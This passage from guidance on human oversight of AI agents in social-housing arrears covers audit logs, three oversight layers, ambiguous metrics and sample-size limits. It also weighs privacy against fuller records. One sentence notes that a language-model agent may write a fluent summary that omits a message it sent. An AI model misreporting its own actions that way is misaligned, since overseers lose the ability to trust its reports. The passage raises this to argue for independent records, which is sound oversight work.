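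A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. In a common design, each entry includes a code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, the codes that follow no longer match. Few landlords will face deliberate forgery, but Peabody lost about ten months of call logs around a change of phone system. The same method can reveal entries missing from the middle of a log.

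The audit record should identify the agent, because "the system" could mean the landlord's own rule, a supplier's agent or a contractor's. If two of them write to the same tenant, staff need to know which one to stop. Landlords should take the log from the rent and messaging systems that the agent acts on, and use the agent's own summary only for convenience, because a language model can write a fluent summary that omits a text message it sent.

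The ICO's statutory code on AI and automated decisions is not yet in place, but uncertainty about the rules is a poor excuse for sparse records. The ICO's Richard Nevinson has said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

### Overseeing the system as well as the case

A reviewer who handles one case at a time may never notice that the same fault affects hundreds of tenants. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks at patterns and changes the software or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The table applies these layers to a landlord.

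| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The named reviewer | One tenant's case | Refuse a notice and have the account corrected |
| Systemic | The manager who owns the rules, with finance | Overrides, corrections and failed holds | Pause or change a rule |
| Compliance | An auditor outside the arrears team | Random samples, complaints and legal duties | Order a pause and report to the board |

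In the invented case, Mensah's refusal was real-time oversight, and the pause on the notice rule was systemic oversight. The auditor would then ask whether any of the six other tenants had received earlier notices. One person can fill more than one role in the framework, which helps a small landlord, but nobody should audit their own decisions.

Gaube and colleagues tried out a template based on the framework, using examples from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find unclear responsibilities, but they didn't test whether it reduces errors, and none of their examples concerns housing. Their definition of effective oversight is still useful to landlords because it is based on how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which the number of completed reviews doesn't measure.

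Every convenient measure is ambiguous.

| Measure | A low figure may mean | A high figure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Good proposals, or reviewers who approve everything | Bad proposals, or reviewers who reject sound ones |
| Notices withdrawn after service | Few errors, or nobody looking for them | Many errors, or staff who correct them promptly |
| Complaints upheld | Good service, or weak investigations | Poor service, or honest investigations |
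| Difference between groups of tenants | Equal treatment, or too few cases to tell | Bias, or different circumstances |

An override rate that matches the error rate is still weak evidence that a reviewer is catching the mistakes. Suppose eight of the 200 proposed notices are mistaken. A reviewer who rejects those eight has an override rate of 4%, and so does one who rejects eight sound notices and approves all the mistaken ones. Only someone who rechecks the files can distinguish the two.

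Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's warning that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. A low override rate is therefore a reason to read the reviewers' records. If those records contain real evidence and reasons, the agreement is not a concern. The ICO also said that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding the system, so a landlord shouldn't set a target for either a high or a low override rate.

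The figures are most useful together. If overrides fall while withdrawn notices rise, reviewers are probably missing errors that someone finds later. The ICO advises checking the automated system for a fault if tenants who challenge a decision often succeed.

Differences in error rates between groups take longest to establish. The software proposes 200 notices a month, or 2,400 a year. A group that accounts for 5% of them would have 120 notices, of which about five would be mistaken at a 4% error rate. One or two more errors would change the group's rate noticeably but would not be evidence of bias. The landlord would need several years of data, or could pool its figures with similar landlords that use the same software.

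### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor picks 100 of the year's 2,400 notices at random, checks each against the bank receipts and correspondence, and finds no errors. The error rate across all the notices could still be about 3%, so the board can't conclude that the process makes no mistakes.

If 3% of notices were mistaken, the auditor would find nothing wrong about once in every 20 samples of 100 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical convention, a sample of 100 with no mistakes therefore rules out error rates above roughly 3%, but not lower ones. At 2,400 notices a year, a 3% error rate would mean 72 mistaken notices.

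Dividing three by the sample size gives the approximate limit when the auditor finds no errors. After 300 clean checks, the limit falls to about 1%, or 24 notices a year. At 30 minutes each, those checks take 150 hours. A landlord could spread them over the year by checking 25 notices a month. If the auditor finds an error, the approximation no longer applies and the limit is higher.

These limits assume that the auditor would recognise every error, but an auditor who only rereads the rent account would miss some. The ICO expects organisations to set the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance in advance. If the tolerance is not set first, a board that learns of a 2% error rate will be tempted to decide that 2% is acceptable.

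The auditor should sample refused notices and released holds as well as served notices. A reviewer who refuses too many notices can let tenants fall further into debt, and an auditor who sampled only served notices would miss this.

### Privacy and the cost of fuller records

A landlord's chief executive in London told the Housing Ombudsman that recording every communication with a resident was time-consuming and "not always necessary unless the issue becomes a complaint". Nobody knows in advance which phone call will matter, but the executive has a point about the burden, and staff with too much to write may write less carefully. In the Ombudsman's follow-up survey, 46% of complaint handlers reported barriers to good record-keeping. Time pressure was the second most common barrier, after inadequate systems.

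Landlords should therefore keep the full record only for material decisions. For a reminder text, the software can store the data, the rule version and the message automatically. For a notice, it can fill in everything except the evidence and the reason. If the reviewer takes five minutes to add those, 200 notices a month take nearly 17 hours. That is a small amount of work compared with searching for records later. The Ombudsman had to chase landlords for evidence in 42% of its requests in 2022–23, and one landlord took 234 working days to supply it.

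Privacy is a more serious objection, because a fuller record contains more information about tenants and more people may see it. The Housing Ombudsman notes that in November 2023 the ICO reprimanded a council landlord for disclosing a domestic abuse victim's new address to her ex-partner. Copying a tenant's whole file into every audit record would create more places from which an address could leak. The fixed copy should contain only the data that the software used and the reviewer relied on. If a tenant sends a bank statement to prove one payment, the record should include the date and amount of that payment, but not the tenant's other transactions.

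Health information needs the same restraint. The follow-up report describes a landlord that agreed adjustments with a resident, including extra time on the phone and plainer explanations, and recorded them so that staff saw an alert. With an alert like this, staff can know how to treat the resident without all of them seeing the diagnosis. The details can stay in a restricted file that the audit record refers to.

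The Ombudsman also recommends removing temporary vulnerabilities from records once they no longer apply. If staff delete the entry everywhere, they destroy the evidence of what a reviewer knew when approving a notice. It is better to delete it from the live file, so that it no longer influences anyone, and keep it in the locked audit record until a fixed date. Six years would be defensible for a notice that led to court, since that is the usual time limit for contract claims in England. The record for a reminder text that caused no dispute could be deleted much sooner.

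Fuller logs also show a lot about staff, including how long each reviewer spent on a case. Managers need those times to see whether anyone is approving notices in seconds. If they also use them to rank reviewers by speed, reviewers will soon spend three minutes on cases that used to take them 30.
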